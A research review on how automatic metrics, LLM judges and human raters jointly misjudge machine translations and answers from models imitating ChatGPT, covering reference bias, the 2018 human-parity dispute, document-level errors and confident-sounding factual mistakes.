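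Adding a second reference of the same kind didn't help, probably because the two translators had similar habits. When the researchers bought a second professional translation and gave BLEU both, its correlation with human ratings was 0.75, compared with 0.76 for the second translation alone.

Only the metric failed here. BLEU gave higher scores to literal output, while raters working from the source preferred the more natural systems. Freitag and colleagues suspect that raters also mildly prefer literal translations, because a translation that follows the source's word order is easier to check. Raters did score the paraphrased references slightly lower than the originals (81.8 versus 85.3 for the WMT set). But rewriting a sentence as much as possible can also lose some of its meaning, and the study didn't separate the two explanations.

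### Replacing the source or the reference

COMET receives the source as well as the reference, so it could detect conflicts between them. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) tests which of the two matters more and argues that the source should. Its example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which doesn't make clear whose proposal it was. If the reference makes it Mohan's, a translation that makes it Ravi's or keeps the ambiguity may be just as faithful.

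Their test keeps a good translation fixed and changes what surrounds it:

1. Score the translation g with its own source s and reference r. Call the result M(s, g, r).
2. Replace the source with one from an unrelated example, s′, and compute M(s′, g, r). The translation is now wrong, because it has nothing to do with the source.
3. Restore the source, replace the reference with an unrelated one, r′, and compute M(s, g, r′). The translation is still good.

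The comparison is the ratio of the two score drops:

[M(s, g, r) − M(s, g, r′)] / [M(s, g, r) − M(s′, g, r)]

A metric that measured faithfulness to the source would lose many points in step 2 and few in step 3, so its ratio would be well below 1. The researchers ran the test on 6,902 examples in 14 translation directions, taken from ACES, a collection of translation errors for testing metrics. XCOMET-XXL is a later metric in the COMET family that was also trained to detect individual errors. MetricX-24 is a Google metric on which lower scores are better, so its scores rise when it detects a problem.

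| Metric | Original score | Source replaced | Reference replaced | Ratio | Examples where the reference mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 10.43 | 99.54% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 1.50 | 96.18% |
| MetricX-24 | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 | 1.34 | 74.91% |

COMET gave an average score of 0.840 to translations of entirely different sentences, as long as they still resembled the reference. When a good translation was paired with an unrelated reference, its average score fell by about half. In every translation direction, this drop was at least 8 times as large as the drop from replacing the source. COMET does use the source, since replacing it lowered the score in 98% of examples, but usually only slightly.

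The newer metrics are much more sensitive to the source. For MetricX-24, the reference mattered 1.68 times as much as the source in translations into English, but the two mattered about equally in translations out of English (a ratio of 0.99). Gain and colleagues suggest that the metric may rely on whichever text is in English, but their test can't confirm this because every direction included English. The test also didn't cover MetricX-25, which *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* found significantly better than its predecessor on individual segments.

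An unrelated sentence is a much cruder error than a wrong name, so these ratios don't measure how often a metric mis-scores real translations. Step 2 also leaves the translation and the reference in agreement, and a model can easily detect that match because they are in the same language. The test does show that including the source in a metric's input doesn't ensure that the metric uses it.

LLM judges may have a similar weakness. Gain and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked systems slightly less accurately with both the source and the reference (0.876) than with the reference alone (0.891). Newer judges seem to need the reference less. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash graded translations using the source, and adding a reference changed its correlation with human ratings by less than 0.07. That study didn't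 test incorrect references.

### How often references are wrong, and whether metrics notice

When machine translation was poor, an occasional error in the reference mattered little. At WMT, professional annotators mark errors in the human reference as they do in the machine translations, so it gets a rank too. Kim and colleagues collected those ranks. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it came first in none:

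| WMT 2024 pair | Rank of human reference | Reference segments with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |
| English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
| English to German, reference B | 6th of 19 | 41.9% |
| English to German, reference A | 9th of 19 | 47.6% |

These ranks mean that some systems now translate better than the reference text that metrics compare them with, and a system can lose points where it improves on that text. The ranks alone don't establish human parity, the claim that machines translate as well as people.

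The REBEAL benchmark tests how metrics respond to bad references. Kim and colleagues started with 705 English segments and their corrected human translations into German, Chinese and Korean. They corrupted these reference translations in seven ways, then scored the same machine translations against the clean and corrupted versions. The violation rate is the share of segments where the corrupted reference produced the higher score.

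| Corruption | What happens to the reference | chrF | XCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor noise | Letters scrambled or deleted | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Source copy | Fragments of English left in | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Wrong language | Translation into a third language | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Unaligned sentence | Neighbouring segment used instead | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Content addition | Neighbouring segment added | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
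| Polarity flip | Negation added or removed | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Entity swap | Names replaced with others of the same type | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Swapped names caused by far the most trouble. The violation rate was 0.95 for BERTScore and 0.65 for UniTE, another learned metric. In the segments with the fewest swaps, the rates for XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL rose to 0.38 and 0.30. Name errors in real references are mostly of this subtler kind. Among WMT reference segments with a marked name error, 87% had exactly one. The swaps also changed how the metrics ranked nine translation systems. Of the 36 pairs of systems, chrF reversed the order of six to eight, depending on the language, while the two strongest metrics reversed one to three.

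The chrF result is doubtful. Swapping names raised chrF by an average of 43 points on a 100-point scale, but changing a name can't make a reference that much more similar to an existing translation. In the paper's German example, the source is about battery life and contains no name, and the "swapped" reference rewrites most of the sentence. Some swapped references may have been closer to the machine translations because of this new wording, which would inflate the other metrics' violation rates too. The paper's conclusion that no metric detects a swapped name is also too strong, since the two best metrics gave the swapped reference a higher score in only about a quarter of segments.

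A low violation rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. REBEAL counts it as a success when a translation's score falls because someone has damaged the reference. Replacing the reference with a neighbouring segment is nearly the same as step 3 of the test by Gain and colleagues, who treat a large fall as a fault. Ideally, a correct translation's score wouldn't change at all when the reference is bad. A metric could have a violation rate of zero and still give a correct "Madrid" a lower score whenever the reference has "Berlin".

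Kim and colleagues also looked at naturally occurring errors. WMT 2024 has two human references for English to German, so they scored one as a translation against the other, using 288 segments in which annotators had found no error in the scored one. XCOMET-XXL's average was 0.961 when the other reference was also clean and 0.910 when it had an error. But the average for CometKiwi-XXL, which doesn't use a reference, fell further, from 0.963 to 0.895. The segments with flawed references were probably harder, so the drop in XCOMET-XXL's score can't be attributed to the reference errors.

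### What the rater can see

Kim and colleagues checked the benchmark by showing native speakers the English source with the clean and corrupted references in random order. Two people judged each of 300 examples per language pair. They preferred the clean reference 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties. Many corruptions were glaring, and the side-by-side comparison made the differences easy to find. Still, the sample included swapped names, which are easy to check against a source.

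In one of the paper's examples, "Vicente Siso's painting is exhibited" becomes "Pablo Picasso's painting is exhibited". Both sentences are fluent, and the wrong one is arguably more plausible. A rater who had the wrong version as the reference, and no source to check it against, would mark down a translation that named Siso. REBEAL didn't test raters under these conditions. The closest evidence is the two unfair scores in the study by Ma and colleagues, where the raters had no source and trusted the reference.

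Not seeing the source may also help explain why WMT 2020's crowd workers ranked a human translation last for Chinese to English. They may have marked it down for departing from the reference. Professionals who saw the source ranked it much higher, but they were also more skilled, so the source may explain only part of the difference.

Picinini (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found that raters who read translations in context, without the source, reached overall conclusions comparable to those of bilingual raters. Raters can use the surrounding sentences to notice a name that changes halfway through a document, but not one that is wrong throughout.

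Metrics that don't use references also have problems. *Penalizing Length* found that MetricX-24 was less biased against long translations when it had a reference, though the bias didn't disappear. *In the Blind* (2026) notes that reference-based metrics were still among those that agreed best with human ratings at WMT 2025. It builds substitute references by generating machine translations, choosing among them with reference-free metrics and having a language model repair weak choices. It warns that any bias in the selection carries over to every evaluation that uses these references. If the selecting metrics score fluent mistakes highly, those mistakes become part of the references used to judge other translations.

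Developers can keep using reference translations for their metrics as long as human raters compare translations with the source text. If the reference contains a wrong name, a correct translation will then get a lower metric score but not a lower human score, and the disagreement gives developers a reason to investigate. If the raters see only the reference, both scores fall and there is no disagreement to expose the error.

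## Translation: the 2018 claim of human parity and sentences judged alone

Showing raters the source text protects them from a misleading reference, but they can still miss errors that are visible only across several sentences. Such errors were central to a dispute over *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), which reported that Microsoft's latest system translated Chinese news as well as professional translators did. Microsoft released its translations and ratings, and within months two other teams had used them to challenge the claim.

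### What Microsoft claimed

Under Microsoft's definition, a system reaches human parity on a test set if raters' scores for its translations don't differ significantly from their scores for human ones. This standard is lenient because small or noisy studies often fail to detect real differences. An equivalence test is stricter because researchers must decide in advance how large a difference they will tolerate, then show that the real one is smaller.

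The ratings were careful by the standards of the time. To avoid reference bias, Hassan and colleagues hired bilingual crowd workers to score each translation against the Chinese source from 0 to 100. Three workers scored every sentence, and the researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch careless workers. But the workers saw isolated sentences in random order.

| Translation | Human score | BLEU, WMT's reference | BLEU, new reference |
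|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 | 28.07 | 20.70 |
| New human translation | 68.5 | – | – |
| Sogou, best system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 | 26.37 | 19.71 |
| WMT's human translation | 62.1 | – | – |
| Microsoft Translator | 56.0 | 24.38 | 17.12 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 | 33.56 | 17.70 |

With the new human translation as the reference, BLEU scores matched the raters' judgment that Microsoft's research system was best, Sogou came next and the two public services were well behind. With WMT's older reference, Google Translate scored highest, perhaps because whoever wrote that reference had started from Google's output. Hassan and colleagues had seen crowd translators do this. They considered reference-based metrics nearly useless for judging translations of near-human quality, so they based the parity claim on the human ratings.

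The scores of 69.0 and 68.5 came from one sample of sentences, which the workers rated three times. Microsoft also ran the evaluation once on each of three fresh samples. When scores were adjusted for how harshly each worker rated, the new human translation scored higher than all of Microsoft's systems on all three samples, but never significantly. The researchers chose not to pool these samples, so each comparison had about a third as many ratings as the main result.

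### Errors that cross sentence boundaries

Microsoft's system translated each sentence without seeing the rest of the article. Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence when the context makes it clear. Suppose an article says that Ms Li resigned yesterday, and the next sentence has no subject. The system might write:

> Ms Li resigned yesterday.
> He had worked there for twenty years.

The second sentence is a reasonable translation of its own source, so a rater who sees only that sentence has no reason to mark it down. Anyone who reads both sentences can tell that "he" is wrong. A metric that scores each sentence against its own source misses the error for the same reason the rater does.

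BLEU does a little better, because the person who wrote the reference had read the article and used "She". But one wrong word lowers the score very little, as with "Berlin" and "Madrid". "He had worked there for twenty years" scores 84.1 against that reference, while the correct "She had worked there for two decades" scores 54.1. Over a whole test set, harmless differences in wording would hide most errors like this one.

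Names and terms can go wrong in the same way. In a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator always called it "WeChat Move the Car", while Microsoft's system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". "Twitter" is wrong even in a sentence judged alone, but a rater who saw only one sentence could accept "WeChat Move" without knowing that the name had changed. Picinini gives a more recent example, from a review of the Great Wall of China. Portuguese has separate words for an interior wall, a garden wall and a city's defensive wall, and the system used all three in translating the review.

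### Separating the effects of text, raters and context

The app example comes from *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018), which tested whether raters needed to see the whole article. It used only articles originally written in Chinese. The raters were translators with at least three years of professional experience, and they compared Microsoft's version with the human one, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole articles of about eight sentences.

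Four translators judged which version conveyed the source better. Excluding ties, they chose the human version in 86 of 189 comparisons of single sentences (46%), which was not a significant preference. For whole articles they chose it in 104 of 178 (58%), a significant preference. Errors that cross sentence boundaries explain this change better than small preferences adding up over an article, because the single-sentence choices leaned slightly towards the machine. Läubli and colleagues found such errors in articles where translators had been divided over the sentences but strongly preferred the human version of the whole.

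Another group of translators judged only the quality of the English, without seeing the source. They preferred the human version 62% of the time for single sentences and 69% of the time for whole articles, so judging sentences alone didn't hide every difference. Läubli and colleagues suggest that the translators who saw the source, most of them native Chinese speakers, may have been more tolerant of literal English. Agreement between translators was low throughout, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.32.

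Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) also pointed out in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that half of the Chinese test sentences came from English news that WMT had translated into Chinese, so the systems were translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which may make it easier for a machine to translate. Five bilingual raters (two professional translators and three language-technology researchers) ranked the translations with the neighbouring sentences in view. Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method for rating competitors from pairwise results.

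| What changed | What stayed the same | Human translation's lead over Microsoft's |
|---|---|---|
| Originally English text to originally Chinese text | Same five raters, neighbouring sentences visible | −0.29 to 0.74 |
| Non-translators to professional translators | Originally Chinese text, neighbouring sentences visible | 0.38 to 1.05 |

The lead was significant in the professionals' ratings but not in the non-translators' ratings, where it was 0.38. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.254 compared with 0.130. But one group had two people and the other had three, so individual habits could account for some of the difference.

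The evidence about the original language is stronger, because Toral and colleagues also found the effect in Microsoft's own data. For the sentences originally written in Chinese, Microsoft's crowd workers, judging each sentence in isolation, had scored the human translation significantly higher than the system's. By Microsoft's definition, then, the system had not reached parity on original Chinese text.

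BLEU and the crowd workers both ranked Microsoft's system above its rivals, and neither could properly penalize it for ignoring the rest of the article. Professional translators exposed the problem when they read whole articles. But the case is less clear as a shared failure because the system may well have translated individual sentences better than its rivals did, and because half of the test text gave machines an advantage unrelated to context.

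### Crowd workers and professional translators

WMT fixed some of these problems in 2019 by using only texts originally written in the source language and showing raters the sentences of a document in order, though still one at a time. The raters were crowd workers and machine translation researchers. The results implied that machines had matched human translators from German to English and from English to Russian, and beaten them from English to German.

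Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, re-evaluated the leading system, from Facebook, on about 300 sentences per direction. Raters saw the neighbouring source sentences and could open the whole source document. The table shows how often professional translators chose the human translation, excluding ties.

| Direction | WMT 2019 claim | Human version chosen | Toral's result |
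|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Better than human | 51% | Parity |
| English to Russian | Parity | 55% | Human better |
| German to English, first human translation | – | 48% | Parity |
| German to English, second human translation | Parity | 60% | Human better |

For German to English, WMT's raters did not see the source. They graded the machine output and the second human translation by comparing each with the first human translation. The professionals in Toral's study preferred the second translation to the first, so WMT had used the worse translation to grade the better one. The worse one also resembled the machine output more closely, which probably raised the machine's score.

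The only non-translator who rated German to English preferred the machine translation to the better human one 66% of the time and the human one 19% of the time. For English to Russian, however, non-translators preferred the human version about as clearly as the professionals did. Toral asks whether professional opinion should decide the matter, since most people who use machine translation aren't translators. If ordinary readers see no difference, perhaps that is enough for parity. This argument is reasonable for style but weaker for meaning, because a reader can act on a mistranslation without noticing it.

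Freitag and colleagues provide a larger comparison of the two kinds of rater. Besides error marking, they had crowd workers and professional translators score the WMT 2020 translations from 0 to 6. Both groups saw the source and could scroll through the whole document, so the main difference was expertise, although the professionals also gave three ratings per segment instead of one. These are four of the ten Chinese-to-English entries, with ranks in brackets:

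| Entry | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 3.43 (1) |
| Human translation B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 3.62 (2) |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 5.03 (3) |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 5.34 (7) |

The crowd workers scored all ten entries between 4.83 and 5.11, so their ranking means little. They had the context that Microsoft's raters lacked, but could still hardly tell the human translations from the machine ones. The professionals clearly separated the two, and the gap looked larger when professionals had to mark each error.

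Raters without translation training seem to prefer literal translations. One of the English-to-German entries was a reference that linguists had paraphrased. WMT's raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last of ten, while the crowd workers ranked it fifth and the professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* found in 2025 that crowd workers still tended to rank freer human translations below literal machine ones.

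Automatic metrics underrated human translations too. When Freitag and colleagues compared only machine translations, the metrics' average rank correlation with the professionals' error marking was 0.64 for English to German and 0.44 for Chinese to English. When they included human translations, it dropped to 0.12 and 0.16. This is better evidence of a shared failure than the 2018 case, because both the metrics and the less expert raters ranked good human translations too low, as the professionals' marking of specific errors showed. The reasons may differ. The metrics relied on a reference that a free translation didn't match, while the crowd workers had the source and may have missed subtle mistranslations in the machine output.

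### Systems now match or exceed the references

Current systems match or exceed human references on standard tests, even though test conditions are much better than in 2018. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used professional annotators, original-language texts and whole documents. The human reference ranked in the top group of translations for only 6 of 15 language pairs, continuing the decline seen at WMT 2024. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* also found that machine translations are now more accurate than the human reference.

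A reference is only one translator's work, so beating it doesn't mean beating the best translators. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic metric that gave human translations written from scratch an average rank of 13.3 and machine translations that people had corrected an average of 1.3, the best of any entry. The correctors may have produced better translations, or the metric may favour text that started as machine output. The paper leaves the question to human raters.

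The 2018 evaluation was still flawed. Raters who see only isolated sentences can give the same score to a system that gets every "Ms Li" right and one that calls her "he". Judging sentences alone would be just as uninformative for today's systems, which can read a whole document before translating it. Human raters and automatic metrics can also disagree under the newer protocol. At WMT 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower.

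### Showing raters a document doesn't ensure that they judge it

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested whether the newer protocol captures problems that cross sentence boundaries. They used English-to-Korean translations of 23 documents from WMT 2025, produced by nine systems and a human translator. Ten professional translators rated each segment using Error Span Annotation (ESA), which has a 100-point scale. They saw segments alone, in a document from a single system, or in a document pieced together from several systems, where names, terms and levels of politeness could change from one segment to the next.

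| What the translators saw | Average score | Errors per segment | Seconds per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment alone | 85.56 | 2.36 | 76 |
| Document from one system | 86.11 | 2.31 | 61 |
| Mixed document | 86.93 | 2.37 | 56 |

The mixed documents scored slightly higher than the coherent ones. Unlike Microsoft's team, the researchers ran an equivalence test, which showed that the difference was within their limit of 3 points. All 14 automatic metrics, including those designed for whole documents, also gave the two kinds of document equivalent scores.

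People could notice the inconsistency when they looked for it. In a separate test, three raters compared matching passages from the two kinds of document and chose the one that read like the work of a single translator. They picked the coherent passage 87.3% of the time. The paper concludes that the protocol is at fault, because raters score each segment and have nowhere to record a judgment of the document.

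That explanation is plausible, but a change in style isn't always an error. Some raters may have noticed the changes and decided they didn't matter. Mixing systems made the documents less consistent without adding mistranslated pronouns, which raters might have penalized more. The study also covers only one language pair, and nearly half its annotations come from two literary documents.

Metrics may need more than an extra check for consistency. When FACET added one, 10.1% of the scores changed, but the ranking of the systems stayed the same. The systems may be similarly consistent, or the check may miss most of the problems.

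WMT's 2026 ratings can't settle this. *In the Blind* reports that annotators marked 561,481 errors, but ESA doesn't require them to categorize errors, so the data doesn't distinguish a name that changes between paragraphs from an ordinary mistranslation. Organizers could ask raters a separate question about each document's consistency, as the Korean study's researchers did in their side-by-side test.

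## Question answering: imitation models that copied style but not knowledge

People who rate answers to factual questions often have only their own knowledge to check them against, whereas people who rate translations can consult the source text. They may therefore favor an answer for its confident tone and tidy layout, and a language model acting as judge may respond to the same features. The best-known example comes from attempts in early 2023 to copy ChatGPT cheaply.

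### Training small models on ChatGPT's answers

By then users had posted so many of ChatGPT's answers online that anyone could collect them and use them to fine-tune, or further train, a freely available model to answer in a similar way. Several groups reported that their copies nearly matched the original. Vicuna's developers estimated that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by training their own imitation models. They started from OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, which have 7 and 13 billion. The training data ranged from 300,000 to 150 million tokens. Most of it came from about 50,000 conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT.

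They then asked 71 crowd workers to compare the copies with ChatGPT on 255 prompts. Workers saw two answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote each, and chose the better one or called them equal. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers left out prompts about code because crowd workers couldn't review those answers reliably.

The workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure includes ties, so the copies won less than 70% of the comparisons, while ChatGPT won about 30%.

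GPT-4 rated answers to the same prompts, and its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd's. They stayed fairly flat as the researchers added training data, and rose when the researchers started from a larger model. But GPT-4 rated the imitation models less favorably than the crowd did. In the paper's charts, it rated at most about half of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

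### Questions with known answers

Natural Questions is a benchmark of short factual questions, such as what the bird in *The Lion King* is called. A model gets credit only if its answer matches a known one (Zazu), so tone and layout don't raise its score. The version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* published a year later (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) added ROUGE scores for summaries of news articles.

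| Model | Natural Questions, % correct | News summaries, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B, trained on general ChatGPT answers | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B, trained on answers for this task | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B, trained on general ChatGPT answers | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B, trained on answers for this task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

Training on general ChatGPT answers made both LLaMA models worse at factual questions. It did not improve their results on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), programming problems or, in the 2024 version, school mathematics. But their ROUGE scores for summarization went up. A developer who looked only at crowd ratings, GPT-4 ratings and ROUGE would have seen good results on all three. The ROUGE gain may well reflect better summaries, since a summarizer can take its facts from the article and mainly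 has to follow the instruction.

Training on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the benchmark did help, so imitation can improve a model on a narrow task if the training data covers it.

The drop on Natural Questions may partly reflect format. A model trained on chat might reply with a full sentence where the benchmark expects one word, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict of this kind. Scoring against reference answers also tends to be too strict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 624 answers that an LLM judge had graded against references. The judge wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the list of acceptable answers was incomplete. A mismatch is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is wrong than a match is that it is right. But format matters less for multiple-choice questions,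 and the imitation models didn't improve on those either.

### The same style with the wrong facts

Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the 13-billion-parameter copy resembled ChatGPT. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit on that resemblance.

| Measure | Before training | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
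| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 20 million tokens, the imitation model sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT. More data only made the layout, length and wording of its answers more similar to ChatGPT's.

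One question was how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, a simple algorithm for training a system by trial and error. REINFORCE learns from the total reward of each attempt, which varies a lot by luck. Actor-critic methods add a second component, the critic, which makes learning steadier by estimating how good a situation is. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct. The copy's answer had the same opening paragraph, list of differences and closing summary, but its first point was that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when in fact it has no critic. The researchers judged the copy's whole answer wrong, but a rater who had never studied the subject would have no reason to prefer ChatGPT's.

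### Why this counts as a shared failure

Unlike BLEU or ROUGE, GPT-4 used no reference here. It read the prompt and two answers, as the crowd workers did, and judged which was better. Its judgments were still an automatic signal, and a developer could easily have taken their agreement with the crowd as confirmation. In translation, a bad reference could mislead both the metric and the human raters, but here neither GPT-4 nor the crowd workers had a reference, and the outside check that worked was comparing the answers with known ones.

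The crowd and GPT-4 agreed on trends that were right, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a failure than it first appears. Starting from a larger model improved the imitation models' benchmark scores, and adding more imitation data didn't. The ratings did mislead people about how close the imitation models were to ChatGPT. The crowd was further off than GPT-4 on this, so comparing their percentages would have given some warning.

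Nobody reported fact-checking the answers to the 255 prompts that the crowd rated, and the benchmarks used different questions, so it is unknown how many wrong answers the raters accepted. If many of the prompts asked for ideas or a draft email, the imitation models may have deserved much of their rating. The case still shows that two signals supported a false conclusion about the models' general ability.

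### Did the copies learn only style?

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained LLaMA models on 12 collections of instructions and answers and found a similar problem with GPT-4 as judge. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Among the 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in an answer, which recalls the preference for length in summaries. GPT-4 also preferred a small model trained partly on OpenAI models' outputs to a much larger one trained only on human-written data:

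| Model | MMLU | School mathematics | Win rate with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, human and OpenAI data | 44.8% | 25.0% | 48.6% |
| 65 billion parameters, human data only | 60.4% | 60.0% | 43.4% |

Eighteen researchers and students separately judged whether each answer was acceptable, which required it to have no significant errors. The larger model did better on this question. Comparing the human judgments with GPT-4's therefore exposed this mistake, perhaps because the raters had more expertise than crowd workers, or because the question drew their attention to errors.

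But Wang and colleagues dispute the conclusion that imitation teaches only style. Training LLaMA 13B on ShareGPT data raised its MMLU score from 42.3% to 49.3% and its mathematics score from 14.5% to 27.0%. The MMLU gain may come mostly from learning the answer format. Wang's group gave the models no worked examples, whereas Gudibande's group gave them five, which would have shown even a model without imitation training how to answer. Format doesn't explain the gain in mathematics, since both groups supplied examples there. The claim that imitation teaches only style is therefore probably too strong as a general rule, though it fits factual knowledge fairly well.

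Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, found a way to test the two kinds of learning separately. A base model learns from a huge body of text, and fine-tuning then changes how it responds. They combined a large base model with the fine-tuning of a small one by calculating the score of each possible next token as

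log p(large base) + [log p(small fine-tuned) − log p(small base)]

and converting the scores back into probabilities. The part in square brackets is the change that fine-tuning made to the small model. Suppose a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small fine-tuned model knows that the user wants a place but gets the city wrong. The large base model knows the city but might continue with his year of birth. Together they give the right city.

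Across three model families, this combination achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from making both parts large. Enlarging only the fine-tuned part mostly made answers more helpful. This supports the idea that a small model can learn ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge. However, GPT-4 scored both helpfulness and accuracy, so the result relies on another LLM judge.

### How many errors people notice in confident answers

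Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, filled part of the gap in the ChatGPT study by checking the facts in the kind of answers that crowd workers rated. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive, or to use simple or complex language. One group of crowd workers rated overall quality, another looked for specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the text was. The researchers then checked a sample of about 300 answers for errors themselves.

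| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowd workers | Factual errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The percentages are shares of answers, excluding refusals. Crowd workers underreported errors throughout, but by much more in assertive answers. They marked more errors in the cautious answers than in the assertive ones, although the researchers found twice as many in the assertive ones. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false. Complex language had no clear effect on how many errors the workers reported.

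The researchers' figures are rough. If they divided their sample evenly, they checked about 60 answers per instruction, so 24.6% is about 14 answers and 12.5% is about 7. They also knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests how tone could have this effect. Workers saw some answers paired with the wrong prompt. They marked more factual errors in these answers, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A bad overall impression apparently made them judge the facts more harshly, so a good one could plausibly make them more lenient.

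Hosking and colleagues didn't test an automatic judge, so their study doesn't show whether one would make the same errors as human raters. Evidence about automatic judges is mixed. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of LLM judges, lists assertiveness as a positive attribute with an accuracy of 64.9%, where 50% appears to mean no preference. But qualification, which seems to be the opposite, is at 64.6%. Both may be more common in detailed answers. The evidence on layout is clearer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that reward models' preference for structured answers was closer to people's than their preference for any other feature it tested, so if people like lists too much, comparing them with a reward model won't reveal it.

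### Does style deserve credit?

One could object that the raters weren't fooled, because they were judging something different from what the benchmark measured. They had to choose the better answer overall, and a clear layout can make an answer better. The copies also followed instructions much better than the models they started from and produced less toxic text. Gudibande and colleagues count both as real benefits.

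That is a fair defence of some of the 70%. It doesn't work for the study by Hosking and colleagues, because those workers answered a separate question about factual errors and were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Preferring a confident answer may be reasonable, but it doesn't justify marking a wrong date as correct.

Tone also differs from layout because readers use it to decide what to check. A friend who says "I think it was 1988" is warning you that the date may be wrong. That cue is useful only if people sound less sure when they are more likely to be wrong. The imitation model sounded authoritative in 98% of its answers but got 85% of the Natural Questions wrong, so its tone could hardly have helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

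Training on ratings could make this worse. In Hosking's data, assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, also sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. The models differed in other ways too, so the researchers call this finding preliminary. Agreeing with the user can earn approval in a similar way.

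### Thorough legal reasoning and correct predictions

An answer can also impress by being thorough. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to predict how the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in recent freedom-of-expression cases and to explain its reasoning. They used three prompts, one with a step-by-step method from a legal expert. Three senior law students, who had the court's own reasoning to compare against, rated the comprehensiveness of each step from 1 to 5.

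The ratings were almost unrelated to whether the prediction was correct (r = 0.08, p = 0.55). Comprehensiveness averaged 4.27 for correct predictions and 4.20 for wrong ones. Students and LLM judges both ranked the expert's prompt first, but predictions made with it were correct for 77% of rulings, no better than always answering "violation".

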